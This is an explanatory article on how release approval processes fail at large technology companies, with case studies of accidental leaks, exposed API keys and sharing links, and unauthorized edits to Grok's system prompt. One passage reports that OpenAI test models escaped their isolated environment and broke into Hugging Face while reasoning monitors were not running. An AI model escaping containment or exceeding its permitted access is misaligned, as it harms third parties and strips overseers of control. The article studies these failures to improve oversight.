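# How formal release approval processes fail inside large technology companies

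## What a release approval process consists of

A release approval process is the set of reviews and sign-offs that a company requires before it makes something available outside the company, such as a software update, a document or an AI model. A sign-off is a recorded approval by a named person or body. A gate is a point that a release may not pass until a stated condition is met, such as a successful test or a lawyer's agreement. These processes make most sense for companies that release often. *Reliable Product Launches at Scale*, a chapter of Google's book on site reliability engineering (keeping large online services running), notes that a company with one new product every three years hardly needs a detailed process. Google sometimes launched 70 things a week.

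Companies arrange these processes differently, but the same six parts recur. A rule determines which changes need review, somebody prepares evidence about the change, reviewers examine the evidence, and a person or body decides whether to approve the release. Somebody then releases the change, and somebody monitors the results and reverses the release if it goes wrong.

### The trigger

The trigger is the rule that decides whether a change must go through review. Google has a broad trigger, which defines a launch as "any new code that introduces an externally visible change to ...". It still does not cover a spreadsheet on a public web server, because a spreadsheet is not code.

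A broad trigger for review brings in more work than reviewers can handle, so companies sort requests by risk. Google's reviewers picked out launches very unlikely to cause trouble, for example ones with no new server programs and a traffic increase under 10%, and gave them an almost trivial checklist. By 2008 these launches made up 30% of reviews. Google also built tools that switch a feature on for a chosen share of users, and made them more robust so that most uses would need no launch reviewer.

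Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, its internal rulebook for AI products, dates from 2019, and the company rebuilt it over the past year. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), employees answer a few factual questions about a planned release, and software then directs them to the requirements that apply. A release gets a stricter "Sensitive Use" review if its foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Copilot Cowork, an AI agent that sends emails and schedules meetings for its user, went to that review because it acts on its own. The weakness is that the routing depends on answers from employees who may know little about AI risk. Microsoft says it added quality checks alongside the new routing.

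For frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time or close to it, the trigger for review is often a capability rather than a type of change. A developer sets these capability thresholds in a safety framework, a published policy on which risks it tests for and what it must do before releasing a model that poses them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" threshold cannot be released until safeguards sufficiently minimize the associated risks. At "Critical", the safeguards must also be in place during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that the company's Astra model was the first to meet the Critical threshold, for cybersecurity. With capability thresholds, the developer has to test a model before it can know which review the model needs. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 companion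 document on the company's legal duties, partly addresses this problem by saying that OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule that out.

### The evidence

Reviewers look mostly at paperwork and test results. Google's original *Launch Coordination Checklist*, from about 2005, is an example. The launching team had to work out what would happen if a machine or rack failed or a cluster went offline. It also had to supply load tests, a security design review, a code audit and an assessment of spam risk. Other entries covered hard deadlines, external events and whether the launch fell on a Monday or a Friday.

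Checklists grow, so Google at one point required a vice president's approval to add a question to its list. The later rule was that every question should be justified, ideally by a past launch disaster. That keeps the list short, but it also tilts it towards problems that have already happened.

For AI models, the evidence is largely experimental. Red teamers, people who attack a system on purpose to find its faults, probe the model, and other staff run standard tests of what it can do. Microsoft's AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025. For the image generator MAI-Image-2, Microsoft staff also checked more than 2,000 generated pictures by hand. OpenAI reported in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that it gave over 100 outside red teamers access to GPT-4o for several months before its 2024 launch. They worked with a series of snapshots from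 different stages of training. The artifact, meaning the file, package, model or setting that ships, can differ from the version reviewers saw, and their review may then miss its faults. Developers usually summarize the evidence in a system card, a published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards.

A blocking evaluation is a test whose failure halts the release, while other tests only inform the people who decide. OpenAI's current process leans towards the second kind. Its rule against deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels can block a release, but staff decide whether a model has crossed a threshold by a "holistic judgment" across all the evidence. There are decent reasons to rely on judgment, since individual tests are noisy and a model may do better in real use than in testing. But it also leaves more room for argument when the launch date is close.

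The quality of the evidence depends on the staff who prepare it. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### The reviewers and the person who decides

At Google, a small group of launch coordination engineers audited new services, advised the teams building them, and signed off on launches they judged safe. The company set up the full-time team in 2004. It averaged five people, and one of them took 350 launches through the checklist in three and a half years, or about two a week. Google estimates that the whole team handled more than 1,500 in that time. The engineers belonged to the reliability organization, which rewarded them for putting reliability first. But their job also included speeding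 up launches and, whenever a team cut corners to save time, telling everyone involved what might fail.

It is unclear whether the team still exists. The latest public description appears to be *Reliable Launches at Scale*, a conference talk by a Google engineer (Kirsch, 2017). By then, the company had turned the checklist into a self-service tool.

Microsoft's structure has more layers and is certainly still running. Product teams do the first assessment. The Office of Responsible AI runs the Sensitive Use reviews, which covered over 450 cases between July 2025 and June 2026. Experts also advised on nearly 2,500 generative AI releases in the same year. The Responsible AI Council sits above them and is made up of corporate vice presidents from across the business, led by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. It holds oversight meetings quarterly,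 so it can hardly be deciding most cases itself. Microsoft describes much of the reviewers' work as guidance, and its account of release review doesn't specify who can refuse a product outright or how often anyone has.

The joint Deployment Safety Board of Microsoft and OpenAI had a narrower task. Microsoft told the British government in 2023 that the two companies had set up the board's processes in 2021 and had agreed on capability thresholds that would send a model to the board before its first release or a later deployment. Teams from both companies prepared detailed records of how they had found, measured and reduced the risks. GPT-4 went through this procedure, and Microsoft then separately reviewed the model as built into a product, where further safeguards could apply. Microsoft's description did not cover the board's members or voting rules, and what the board did and did not approve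 was later disputed. The board's current status is uncertain. Neither OpenAI's 2026 governance framework nor the release chapter of Microsoft's 2026 report mentions it, though this does not prove that the companies dissolved it.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, recommends what safeguards a model needs, and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, the board's Safety and Security Committee, which dates from May 2024, oversees those decisions and can delay a major release until its concerns are resolved.

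The committee's powers became firmer on paper in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured and signed a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025). Under its terms:

- The committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, not to the for-profit company, and a contract must give it an effective approval right over the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can halt a release even where the risk thresholds would permit one.
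- Its chair may not sit on the for-profit board, but may attend all of that board's meetings and receives its information.
- On safety and security, directors may weigh only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of stockholders.

According to Fortune (2025), the committee had four members at that time. The computer scientist Zico Kolter chaired it, and the rest were three other members of OpenAI's board, including Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led US Cyber Command. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had left the committee in 2024.

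Both OpenAI bodies were still in place in 2026. The company's May framework assigns work to each, and the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, lists the committee as part of its board. It is unclear whether a handful of directors can check a company of this size. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, points out that all the members are part-time and that there is no public sign of staff working for them. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting the Preparedness Framework, which these directors oversee, in August 2026.

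### Publishing

Approval and publication are separate acts, often done by different people using different tools, and requiring a sign-off does not physically stop a file from going out without one. At Google, some changes go straight to live servers from the version control system, where engineers store their work. An engineer "only needs to submit a change to make it go live". This is fast and leaves a good record, but because saving a change also publishes it, any check has to happen beforehand.

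Much depends on who is able to make a release. A side channel here means a way for a small team to publish something or give access to it without going through the sign-off chain, such as an account on a public code site or a cloud folder with a sharing link. In AI products, the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its deployed model, is another side channel because staff can change it without retraining the model. Developers guard model weights more tightly. These are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone with a copy can run it without the developer. OpenAI lists encryption, detailed logs and approval by more than one person among its protections for unreleased weights.

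### Monitoring and rollback

In a staged rollout, a company releases to a small share of users or machines first and widens the release only if nothing goes wrong. Google installs new server software on a few machines in one data centre, watches it under real traffic, extends it to the whole data centre, watches again, and then installs it globally. If the software does not work as expected during the trial period, the installation tool automatically performs a rollback, returning users to the earlier version. Microsoft released Copilot Cowork in slower stages, first to an early-access programme in March 2026 and then to all customers in June.

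How far a company can roll back a release depends on where the artifact ends up. Google's engineers could repair Gmail within hours or days by sending new code to browsers, but they noticed with Android that they could not do the same for software on people's phones. A leaked document or a set of published model weights is even harder to recall, because the company can delete only its own copy. Nearly all the protection for these has to come before publication.

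### Where the parts fail

Most release failures fall under six headings.

| What went wrong | Part that failed | How it usually happens |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody decided to publish | Publishing | A default setting or packaging tool makes a file public |
| A team could publish alone | Publishing | Someone with the right credentials uses a side channel |
| Someone skipped a step or waved it through | Evidence, reviewers | The record shows a sign-off, but no one did the check behind it |
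| The change was exempt | Trigger | The rules class it as minor, or do not cover its type |
| Time ran out | Evidence, reviewers | The launch date holds and the testing shrinks |
| The decision-maker overruled or misreported the review | Decision | Reviewers object, and the release goes ahead or others hear that they agreed |

Monitoring has no row of its own because it happens after the release, when it mostly determines how much damage an earlier failure does.

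Fixing a problem under one heading can cause problems under another. Google's engineers found that colleagues tend to bypass a process they consider too burdensome, especially when rushing to launch. They write that by 2009 the difficulty of launching even a small new service at Google "had become a legend". A company that adds another approval step after each incident should expect more exemptions and more people bypassing the process.

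A single incident can also belong under several headings, because it can be hard to pick one failure as the cause. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. The models were in internal deployment (in use inside their developer before or without public release), which a gate at the point of release does not cover. Not For Private Gain pieced together the sequence from OpenAI's disclosures. On June 27, responders had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that there was no need to stop. After the models crashed an internal server, OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests within days. The monitors that read the models' reasoning were not running on those tests.

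### What incidents can and cannot tell

Public incidents are a selected sample. Outsiders hear of a failure when a customer, journalist or security researcher notices it, when a law forces disclosure, or when the damage is too large to hide. A skipped test that did no harm leaves no trace outside the company, and a gate that worked usually doesn't either. Kolter's committee formally asked OpenAI to delay a model twice, and on many other occasions its requests for more data had the same effect. The public learned this only because Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, and it still doesn't know when or why the committee stepped in. In its account of its reviews, Microsoft reports how many it did but not how many ended in refusal. Without such figures, nobody outside can calculate how often these processes fail or say with confidence that one company's is better than another's,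 though incidents are much better evidence of how a process can break.

Nearly all descriptions of these processes come from the companies themselves, so they are biased toward what is supposed to happen. Google's chapter is unusually frank about shortcomings, perhaps because it was written for other engineers.

Company statements after an incident need the most care. They often blame "human error", which doesn't identify the cause. People often mistype settings or upload the wrong file, and an approval process exists partly to catch these mistakes. Google's engineers count humans among the single points of failure, components that can each bring down a whole system by failing, and try to have as few such points as possible. Readers need to know why one person's mistake could reach the public and which of the six parts of the process should have caught it.

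## Material published by packaging errors and public defaults

Reviewers approve a description of a release, such as a proposed code change or the text of an announcement. Software then builds the release and puts the files on a public server, following settings that somebody chose long ago or never looked at. If those settings include more files than people expect, the company publishes material that nobody considered for release.

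Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, had two accidents of this kind within a week in March 2026. A storage default caused the first and a packaging mistake caused the second. Both put files in public places, whereas a leaked key or an over-broad sharing link gives outsiders access to private ones.

### The draft announcement of Claude Mythos

Anthropic publishes its blog through a content management system, which stores text and images and assembles them into web pages. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* on March 26 that close to 3,000 files in that system were open to the public, although Anthropic had never published them on its news or research pages. Every uploaded file was public unless the user changed a setting, and it typically got its own web address. The file store required no login, so anyone with some technical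 knowledge could list and download its files. Staff probably would not have noticed the problem by looking at the website, because the drafts did not appear there.

Two security researchers, Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, separately found documents in the store. Much of the material was dull, such as unused banners and logos. But it also included plans for an invite-only retreat for European chief executives, an image whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave, and a draft post announcing an unreleased model, Claude Mythos.

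Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that the draft already had headings and a publication date. In the draft, Anthropic described Mythos as "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and warned of coming models that could exploit software flaws faster than defenders could respond. The company therefore planned to give organizations early access so that they could strengthen their own code first. Anthropic had evidently thought hard about how to release the model, but the draft containing the plan was in a publicly accessible data store.

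Fortune told Anthropic about the files on a Thursday, and the company closed public access the same day. It also confirmed that it was testing the model with early customers, so it could no longer choose when the public would hear of Mythos. A spokesperson blamed the leak on "human error in the CMS [content management system] configuration" and said that the files were early drafts, that they did not involve customer data or core infrastructure, and that Anthropic's AI tools had played no part. Somebody had probably forgotten to change a setting, which exposed the files because the system made them public by default.

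### Why a low error rate is not enough

A public default is badly suited to confidential files because even rare mistakes are likely to expose some of them. For example, if staff upload 3,000 confidential files and correctly mark each one private with probability 0.999, the expected number of exposures is 3,000 × 0.001 = 3. The chance of at least one exposure is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. Reducing that chance to 5% would require an error rate of about one in 58,000 uploads, which people setting an option by hand won't achieve.

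These figures are not estimates for Anthropic. Many of its 3,000 files were harmless, and outsiders don't know how many of the confidential ones its staff had marked correctly.

The calculation also assumes that slips are independent, which is doubtful. An employee who has never heard of the default will make the same mistake on every upload. If staff uploaded the files in 30 batches of 100 and chose the setting once per batch, the expected number of exposed files would still be 3. The chance of any exposure would fall to about 3%, but a single slip would expose 100 files. Anthropic's large cache looks more like this pattern, in which one slip exposes many files.

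### The source map in Claude Code

Developers can install Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, from npm, a public registry of software packages. Version 2.1.88, published on March 30 or 31 (accounts differ), included a source map that led to the tool's full source code.

Programmers write software as many separate files, with readable names and explanatory comments. Before a release, a tool called a bundler merges the files, strips out the comments and shortens the names, so "monthlyTotal" might become "a7". The merged file is smaller but much harder to read. It is also harder to fix, because an error report may point only to the 48,000th character of one enormous line. A source map links each position in the merged file to the original file, line and name, and can also contain the full text of the original files. Programmers inside the company ordinarily use it to trace errors, but an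 outsider can use it to undo most of what the bundler did.

Two defaults seem to have made publication more likely. Claude Code uses Bun, a set of JavaScript tools that Anthropic owns, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* reports that Bun produces source maps unless a developer turns them off. NodeSource's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked Claude Code's Entire Source* explains that npm then packs every file the developer has not explicitly excluded. On this account, the source code would be published unless somebody remembered to prevent it.

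NodeSource also pointed to a known bug in Bun. Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, denied any connection. In a reply quoted in AkitaOnRails' *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside* (2026), he said the bug affects a development server that Claude Code does not use.

Accounts also differ on where the code was. Aras (2026), in *Notes from Reading Claude Code's Leaked Source*, writes that the 57-megabyte map itself contained the full text of 1,902 files, more than 512,000 lines. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, the map pointed to a zip archive on Anthropic's cloud storage. Both could be true, and NodeSource describes two routes to the same material. If an archive was open as well, Anthropic made a second, different kind of mistake, which no change to the package would have fixed. Cloudflare storage of this type is private by default,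 as the security firm Penligent points out, so somebody would have had to switch public access on.

Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", and said it had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, blamed a manual deploy step in comments reported in ITPro's *‘There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated’*. He said the fault for such a mistake lies with "the process, the culture, or the infra", never with an individual. His team had already made some improvements to the automation, he said, and more were on the way.

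Paz thought it looked as if somebody had bypassed the normal release safeguards, but Anthropic told Fortune that nobody had (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*). Paz was judging from outside, and Cherny's account fits the company's version, since someone can get a manual step wrong while following the usual procedure. Anthropic's version is still concerning, because it would mean that the safeguards were all in use and did not stop a 57-megabyte debugging file from being published.

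The extent of the harm from the leak is less clear. One commenter quoted by InfoQ argued that anyone who really wanted the material already had it, which is partly right, since the merged version of the code was already on every user's computer. But the original names and comments made the code far easier to follow, and Axios reported that it contained dozens of apparently finished features that Anthropic had not released. The leak did not include the model weights.

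The code also contained a feature called Undercover Mode, which instructs Claude to keep internal information out of its contributions to public software projects. Anthropic had thus recognized that its tools might leak internal names, but this control did not cover leaks through the package itself.

### Copies and takedowns

Chaofan Shou found the source map and announced it on X on March 31. *Inside Claude Code*, a newsletter article, identifies him as an intern at a blockchain startup. By April 3, his post had more than 28.8 million views, according to The Hacker News. One copy of the code on GitHub, a code-sharing site, had over 82,000 forks, which are linked copies made by other users. A fork takes one click, so the count is a poor measure of how many people read the code, but it does show how hopeless a recall had become.

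Anthropic withdrew the faulty version from npm and sent GitHub an overly broad US copyright takedown notice. GitHub removed 8,100 repositories (project folders) because Anthropic had stated that "all or most of the forks" infringed its copyright. According to AkitaOnRails, Anthropic retracted most of the request the next day and asked GitHub to restore everything except one repository and 96 individually listed forks. According to Briefly's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*, Cherny said the wider removals were "not intentional", and a colleague attributed them to "a communication mistake".

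The wording probably explains much of this. GitHub normally asks copyright owners to name each fork, a rule it introduced in *A Better DMCA Process* to avoid disabling unrelated projects. But it has acted against whole networks of more than 100 repositories when the owner alleged that most of the copies infringed. Anthropic's (2025) takedown notice from the previous March contains almost the same sentence, and GitHub applied that notice to 438 repositories. The clean-up therefore shared a fault with the leak, because another company's rule extended Anthropic's request well beyond the short list of files it had in mind.

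Meanwhile, criminals exploited interest in the code. The Hacker News reports that the security company Zscaler found a repository that was presented as the leaked source but installed password-stealing software. Anthropic could not have prevented this by acting faster on GitHub, because the fakes relied only on news of the leak.

### Whether it had happened before

Several reports describe the leak as a repeat, but they differ on the count. Nolan writes that an early version of Claude Code exposed its original code in a similar way in February 2025, and that Anthropic then removed the software and took the public code down. Axios also counts the March 2026 leak as the second in just over a year. InfoQ calls it "reportedly the third instance".

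The evidence for a third leak of Claude Code's source code is thin. *Claude Code source code leaked again via npm source map* (CodePawl, 2026) lists leaks in February 2025, "~Sep 2025" and March 2026, but gives no support for the September date. Noqta (2026) lists two early versions, 0.2.8 and 0.2.28, that supposedly contained source maps in 2025, yet calls the 2026 leak the second. Some writers may have counted two faulty versions from one episode as separate leaks.

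The takedown notices of March 2025 confirm that code Anthropic regarded as its own was spreading on GitHub, but they don't show how it got out. Briefly's *Anthropic sent a takedown notice to a dev*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, presents the dispute as one over reverse-engineering, or working out a program's source from its released form. A developer could have done that with or without a source map.

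There is good evidence for one earlier leak, in February 2025, but not for a second. Under Google's standard for checklist questions, that leak alone would have justified asking whether the package contained source maps. Either Anthropic added no reliable check, or the check it added had stopped working by version 2.1.88.

### Google's Search documentation

Automated tools can also publish internal material by mistake if nobody limits what they may publish. Google maintains public code libraries for outside developers who use its services, and a program generates and uploads much of this material without a person handling each file. In March 2024, that program added documentation for an internal Google system, the Content Warehouse, to a public GitHub repository. The documentation described more than 14,000 attributes, or types of information, many of them related to Search.

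Google removed the material in early May, but by then a public site that hosts documentation for the Elixir programming language had copied it. Search marketing specialists Rand Fishkin and Mike King published analyses at the end of that month. Google confirmed to The Verge that the documents were genuine, but warned against drawing conclusions about Search from incomplete, outdated or out-of-context material. The warning had some basis, because the documents listed what Google's systems could record, but not how much weight each item had in ranking pages or whether Google still used it.

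The upload looked normal because the program, file type and location were all the usual ones. Only the file's subject was wrong. This makes the case harder to guard against than the publication of Anthropic's source map, a type of file that did not belong in the package.

Nolan notes that Apple has made similar mistakes. In 2018 a public file listing the pages of its website revealed the names of new iPhones hours before their launch. In late 2025 the company released a redesigned App Store website with debugging files still active, so anyone with a browser could read the site's internal code.

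### Private defaults, permitted files and inspection

If files are private by default and staff forget to change the setting, an image is missing from a blog post, and the author or a reader will soon complain. With a public default, the same lapse goes unnoticed until an outsider finds the file. A private default adds a step for everything the company does want to publish, and people who upload dozens of images a day may respond by making whole folders public. Keeping drafts and published files in separate stores would avoid much of this, because staff would not have to choose a setting for each file. Neither arrangement helps if somebody deliberately makes the wrong store public, as may have happened with the Claude Code archive.

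For software packages, the closest equivalent is a list of permitted files. npm lets developers list either the files to exclude or the files to include. An exclusion list works only if its author anticipates every kind of unwanted file, including kinds that a future version of the bundler might create. A list of permitted files leaves out anything new by default. If it omits a file the program needs, the program breaks, and ordinary testing should reveal that before release.

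Lists of permitted files can also let source maps through. Developers often permit a whole folder rather than individual files, and bundlers commonly write the source map into the same folder as the finished program. A bundler can also place the map inside the program file itself, where a list of file names cannot exclude it separately.

Inspecting the finished package catches more, because it checks the files themselves instead of the settings that are supposed to produce them. npm has a "dry run" option that lists what a package would contain without publishing it, and NodeSource estimates that checking takes about ten seconds. A 57-megabyte map would have been hard to miss. But someone has to remember to check before every release, and the calculation about private settings applies here too. It is safer to have a script unpack each release, compare its files and total size with those of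 the previous version, search for source code, and stop the release if it finds anything unexpected. The script must examine the exact package that the company uploads, because rebuilding it afterwards could bring the fault back. Signed builds and enforced release checks can guarantee that the inspected package is the one uploaded.

A script that checked for stray file types would not have stopped Google from publishing the Search documentation, because the repository was for documentation. Google would have had to list the services whose documentation the program could publish, and configure the program to block all others.

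Companies can inspect storage in a similar way, by regularly requesting their own files from outside without logging in. Outsiders could reach the Mythos draft in essentially this way. Nolan points out that AI coding tools now make exposed files much easier to find, since they can crawl public files and pick out naming patterns that a person might overlook. An obscure web address, which never protected a confidential file well, now protects it even less.

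## Credentials and publishing rights held by small teams

Software teams could hardly work if they needed central approval for everything that reached outside the company. A programmer testing a model needs an access key, researchers who share code with universities need to add files to a public repository, and whoever maintains a chatbot needs to edit its system prompt when it gives bad answers. Companies grant these rights for daily work, but employees can also use each of them to bypass the reviewers.

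Separate systems control publishing rights for code, storage and models, and the people who run release reviews may not know who holds those rights. A company can therefore have a strict process for launching a model even though many employees could each give outsiders access to it, sometimes without realizing it.

### The xAI key leaks

On March 2, 2025, GitGuardian, a security company that scans public code for exposed passwords and keys, found a key to the application programming interface (API) of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. A member of xAI's technical staff had uploaded it to GitHub along with code, in a settings file of the kind where programmers often keep such keys. Programs use the API to send requests to xAI's models, and they include a key with each request so that the server can identify the user and check which models they may use.

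KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that the key gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained models. One was an unreleased version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, and others had names such as "tweet-rejector" and "grok-spacex-2024-11-04". Eric Fourrier of GitGuardian said that some appeared to have been trained on data from SpaceX and Tesla, two of Musk's other companies. That is plausible, but GitGuardian chose not to investigate further and admits it could only speculate about what the models had learned.

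A leaked key that still works amounts to an unreviewed release because the server gives anyone who has it the same access as the employee it belongs to. Anyone who found the key to the unreleased Grok could question the model much as they could have after a public launch, although nobody had decided it was ready. Internal models may also lack the filters that a company adds to its products.

Exposing the key was a more limited release than leaking model weights, because xAI could end access at any time by revoking it. Carole Winqwist, GitGuardian's marketing chief, warned that an attacker might alter a model or plant malicious code, but the published findings don't show that the key allowed changes to the models. It is not known whether strangers used the key. xAI's server logs might show this, but the company did not respond to KrebsOnSecurity's request for comment.

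A second key leaked on July 13, when Marko Elez, a software developer at the US government's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), published it in a script called agent.py. CPO Magazine's *Controversial DOGE Employee Inadvertently Published API Key* reports that the key gave access to at least 52 models. Tom's Guide's *A leaked xAI security key could put your data at risk* identifies one as grok-4-0709, the latest version of Grok. xAI was already selling Grok 4 by then, so not all 52 models were secret.

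It is unclear why a government employee had a key to models in development. Elez had long worked for Musk's companies, which may explain it. CPO Magazine also mistakenly attributes the earlier leak to DOGE staff, but the code's author had an xAI email address.

### Why a warning to one person was not enough

On March 2, GitGuardian's system automatically emailed a warning to the programmer who wrote the code, along with hundreds of others whose keys it had found. The programmer's address ended in x.ai, but nobody at GitGuardian followed up, and it isn't known whether the employee read the message. The key still worked 59 days later, on April 30, after Philippe Caturegli of the security consultancy Seralys had written about it on LinkedIn.

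GitGuardian then tried to reach the company itself and spent several hours looking for the right address. xAI's website had no security.txt, a standard file that lists where to report security problems. The equivalent file for X, Musk's social network, had expired in January 2024. Once GitGuardian found an address, xAI took 12 hours to reply and asked it to resubmit the report through a bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. A few hours later, somebody deleted the repository and revoked the key without telling GitGuardian. Despite this clumsy handling, xAI fixed the problem within about a day of hearing of it.

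An employee who gets an automated warning might take it for spam, be on leave, or feel too embarrassed to tell anyone. They might also delete the exposed file without revoking the key, which leaves any copies of the key usable. In the July leak, the file disappeared from GitHub shortly after the email to Elez, but the key still worked the next day. The recipient can usually delete the file, but may not know how to revoke the key or have permission to.

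Security expertise does little to prevent credential leaks. In May 2026, KrebsOnSecurity reported that a contractor for CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had kept credentials for several highly privileged cloud accounts in a public GitHub repository.

### Sharing links at Microsoft and SpaceXSI

A web link can also be a credential. In July 2020, AI researchers at Microsoft posted a link on GitHub so that others could download their image-recognition models from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The link contained a shared access signature, a code that gives anyone with the link access to stored files. Whoever creates such a link chooses which files it covers, what visitors may do with them and when it expires.

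The researchers' link covered their whole storage account. Wiz, the cloud security company that found the link in June 2023, reports in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* that it exposed 38 terabytes of private data. This included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. The link also let visitors change and delete files. An attacker could have replaced the models with versions that ran malicious code on the computers of people who loaded them, although Wiz does not report that anyone did. Reviewing the models before publication would not have prevented such a replacement.

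Administrators were unlikely to notice the link, because the user's own browser creates this type of link, so Azure has no record of it and the storage account still looks private. The link should have expired on October 5, 2021, which would have limited the damage. But the next day somebody extended it to 2051, perhaps because downloads had stopped working. Microsoft now recommends that such links last an hour or less.

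Microsoft (2023) wrote that its own scanner had detected the link, but that the finding was wrongly marked as a false alarm. So warning the company is not enough if nobody judges the warning correctly. Microsoft revoked the link two days after Wiz reported it, and said that the incident had exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. The claim about internal services is hard to reconcile with the passwords Wiz found, but the two employees had since left, so their passwords may no longer have worked.

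AI coding tools now give publishing rights to people who have never handled a cloud account. Grok Build, from Grok's developer (by then called SpaceXSI), lets users make small apps and publish them at their own web addresses. 凤凰网's *Grok Build被曝数据暴露* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that the security company Claroc tested 43,551 of these addresses in November 2026. Of the 37,571 still online, 35,578 opened without a login. Most were harmless apps such as games and calculators, but Claroc estimated that 650 to 800 contained private data.

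Employees of SpaceXSI and X had made 24 of the open apps. These contained a confidential onboarding plan for a sales team, a map of sales territories with 594 customer accounts, and proposals to US federal agencies. The apps were taken down after Claroc reported them.

Dent (2026), in *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data*, blamed a flaw in the tool. Claroc said that when its test accounts published an app, the tool selected access for anyone with the link by default. SpaceXSI replied that apps stay private until their creators share them, and that its employees' accounts default to "only me". Both could be right, since staff accounts may have different settings from Claroc's. If so, the employees behind the 24 apps each chose to open them to others, perhaps assuming that nobody would find an address full of random characters. Claroc points out that such addresses can appear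 in searchable records of internet traffic.

### Unauthorized changes to Grok's system prompt

Prompt-editing rights are different because they let the holder change a product that people are already using. In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's system prompt told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change, thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Babuschkin also said that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, and that Musk was not involved. xAI reversed the change once users pointed it out.

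In another reply, quoted by Reason (2025), Babuschkin wished that the employee had talked to him or asked first. This suggests that asking was a courtesy rather than something the software required. He still thought that "the system is working as it should", since users could read the prompt and object. Under that system, the public reviews a change only after it is live. That may be enough to catch an odd instruction that anyone can spot, but it works poorly for changes whose harm is quick or hard to see.

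On May 14, somebody changed Grok's prompt again, and it began telling users on X about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, when they had asked about a picture of a dog or a baseball player. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI once more blamed an unauthorized modification. This time, though, the company said in a statement quoted by Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) that it did have a control: "Our existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented in this incident".

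xAI did not say who had done this or how. Perhaps a senior engineer used emergency access, or perhaps the review was a custom that the software never enforced. The company must have either introduced the process after February or already had it when the first employee changed the prompt alone. In neither case did it stop the change in May.

According to IT-Online, the company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees "can't modify the prompt without review", and set up a round-the-clock team to handle bad answers that automated systems miss.

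### Whether the fixes held

Grok failed again less than two months later. At about 11 pm Pacific time on July 7, 2025, xAI updated code that fed into Grok's account on X, and the update added old instructions to the prompt. Grok then posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI traced the behavior to a few lines, including an instruction not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct".

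This incident doesn't show that xAI broke its promise about unreviewed edits. xAI said nobody had set out to edit the prompt, so even a perfect check on prompt edits could have missed the change. The company did not say whether anyone had reviewed the code update. Outsiders can't tell whether one employee could change the prompt alone, because a blocked edit leaves no public trace.

xAI's monitoring looks worse. The update to Grok was live for 16 hours. xAI says its staff saw bad answers on the morning of July 8, but the company did not switch off Grok's replies until about three in the afternoon. If the promised monitoring team was on duty, it either missed the problem overnight or didn't act on it.

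xAI kept its promise to publish prompts for a while, with gaps. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that the line about political correctness did not appear anywhere in the published history. xAI was copying prompts to GitHub by hand, and he suggested that it make the repository update automatically whenever a new prompt went live. Days later, Willison (2025) noted that xAI had published another prompt change, meant to stop Grok from looking up Musk's views before giving its own.

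In November 2025 xAI was still more open than most of its competitors. *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, found that xAI and Anthropic published system prompts, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not for their frontier systems. But in September 2026 the GitHub page of SpaceXAI, as the company had renamed itself, showed updates to other repositories that month and none to the prompt repository since November 18, 2025. The company has probably stopped keeping its promise to publish the prompts, since Grok is under active development and its prompts seem unlikely to have stayed the same for almost ten months.

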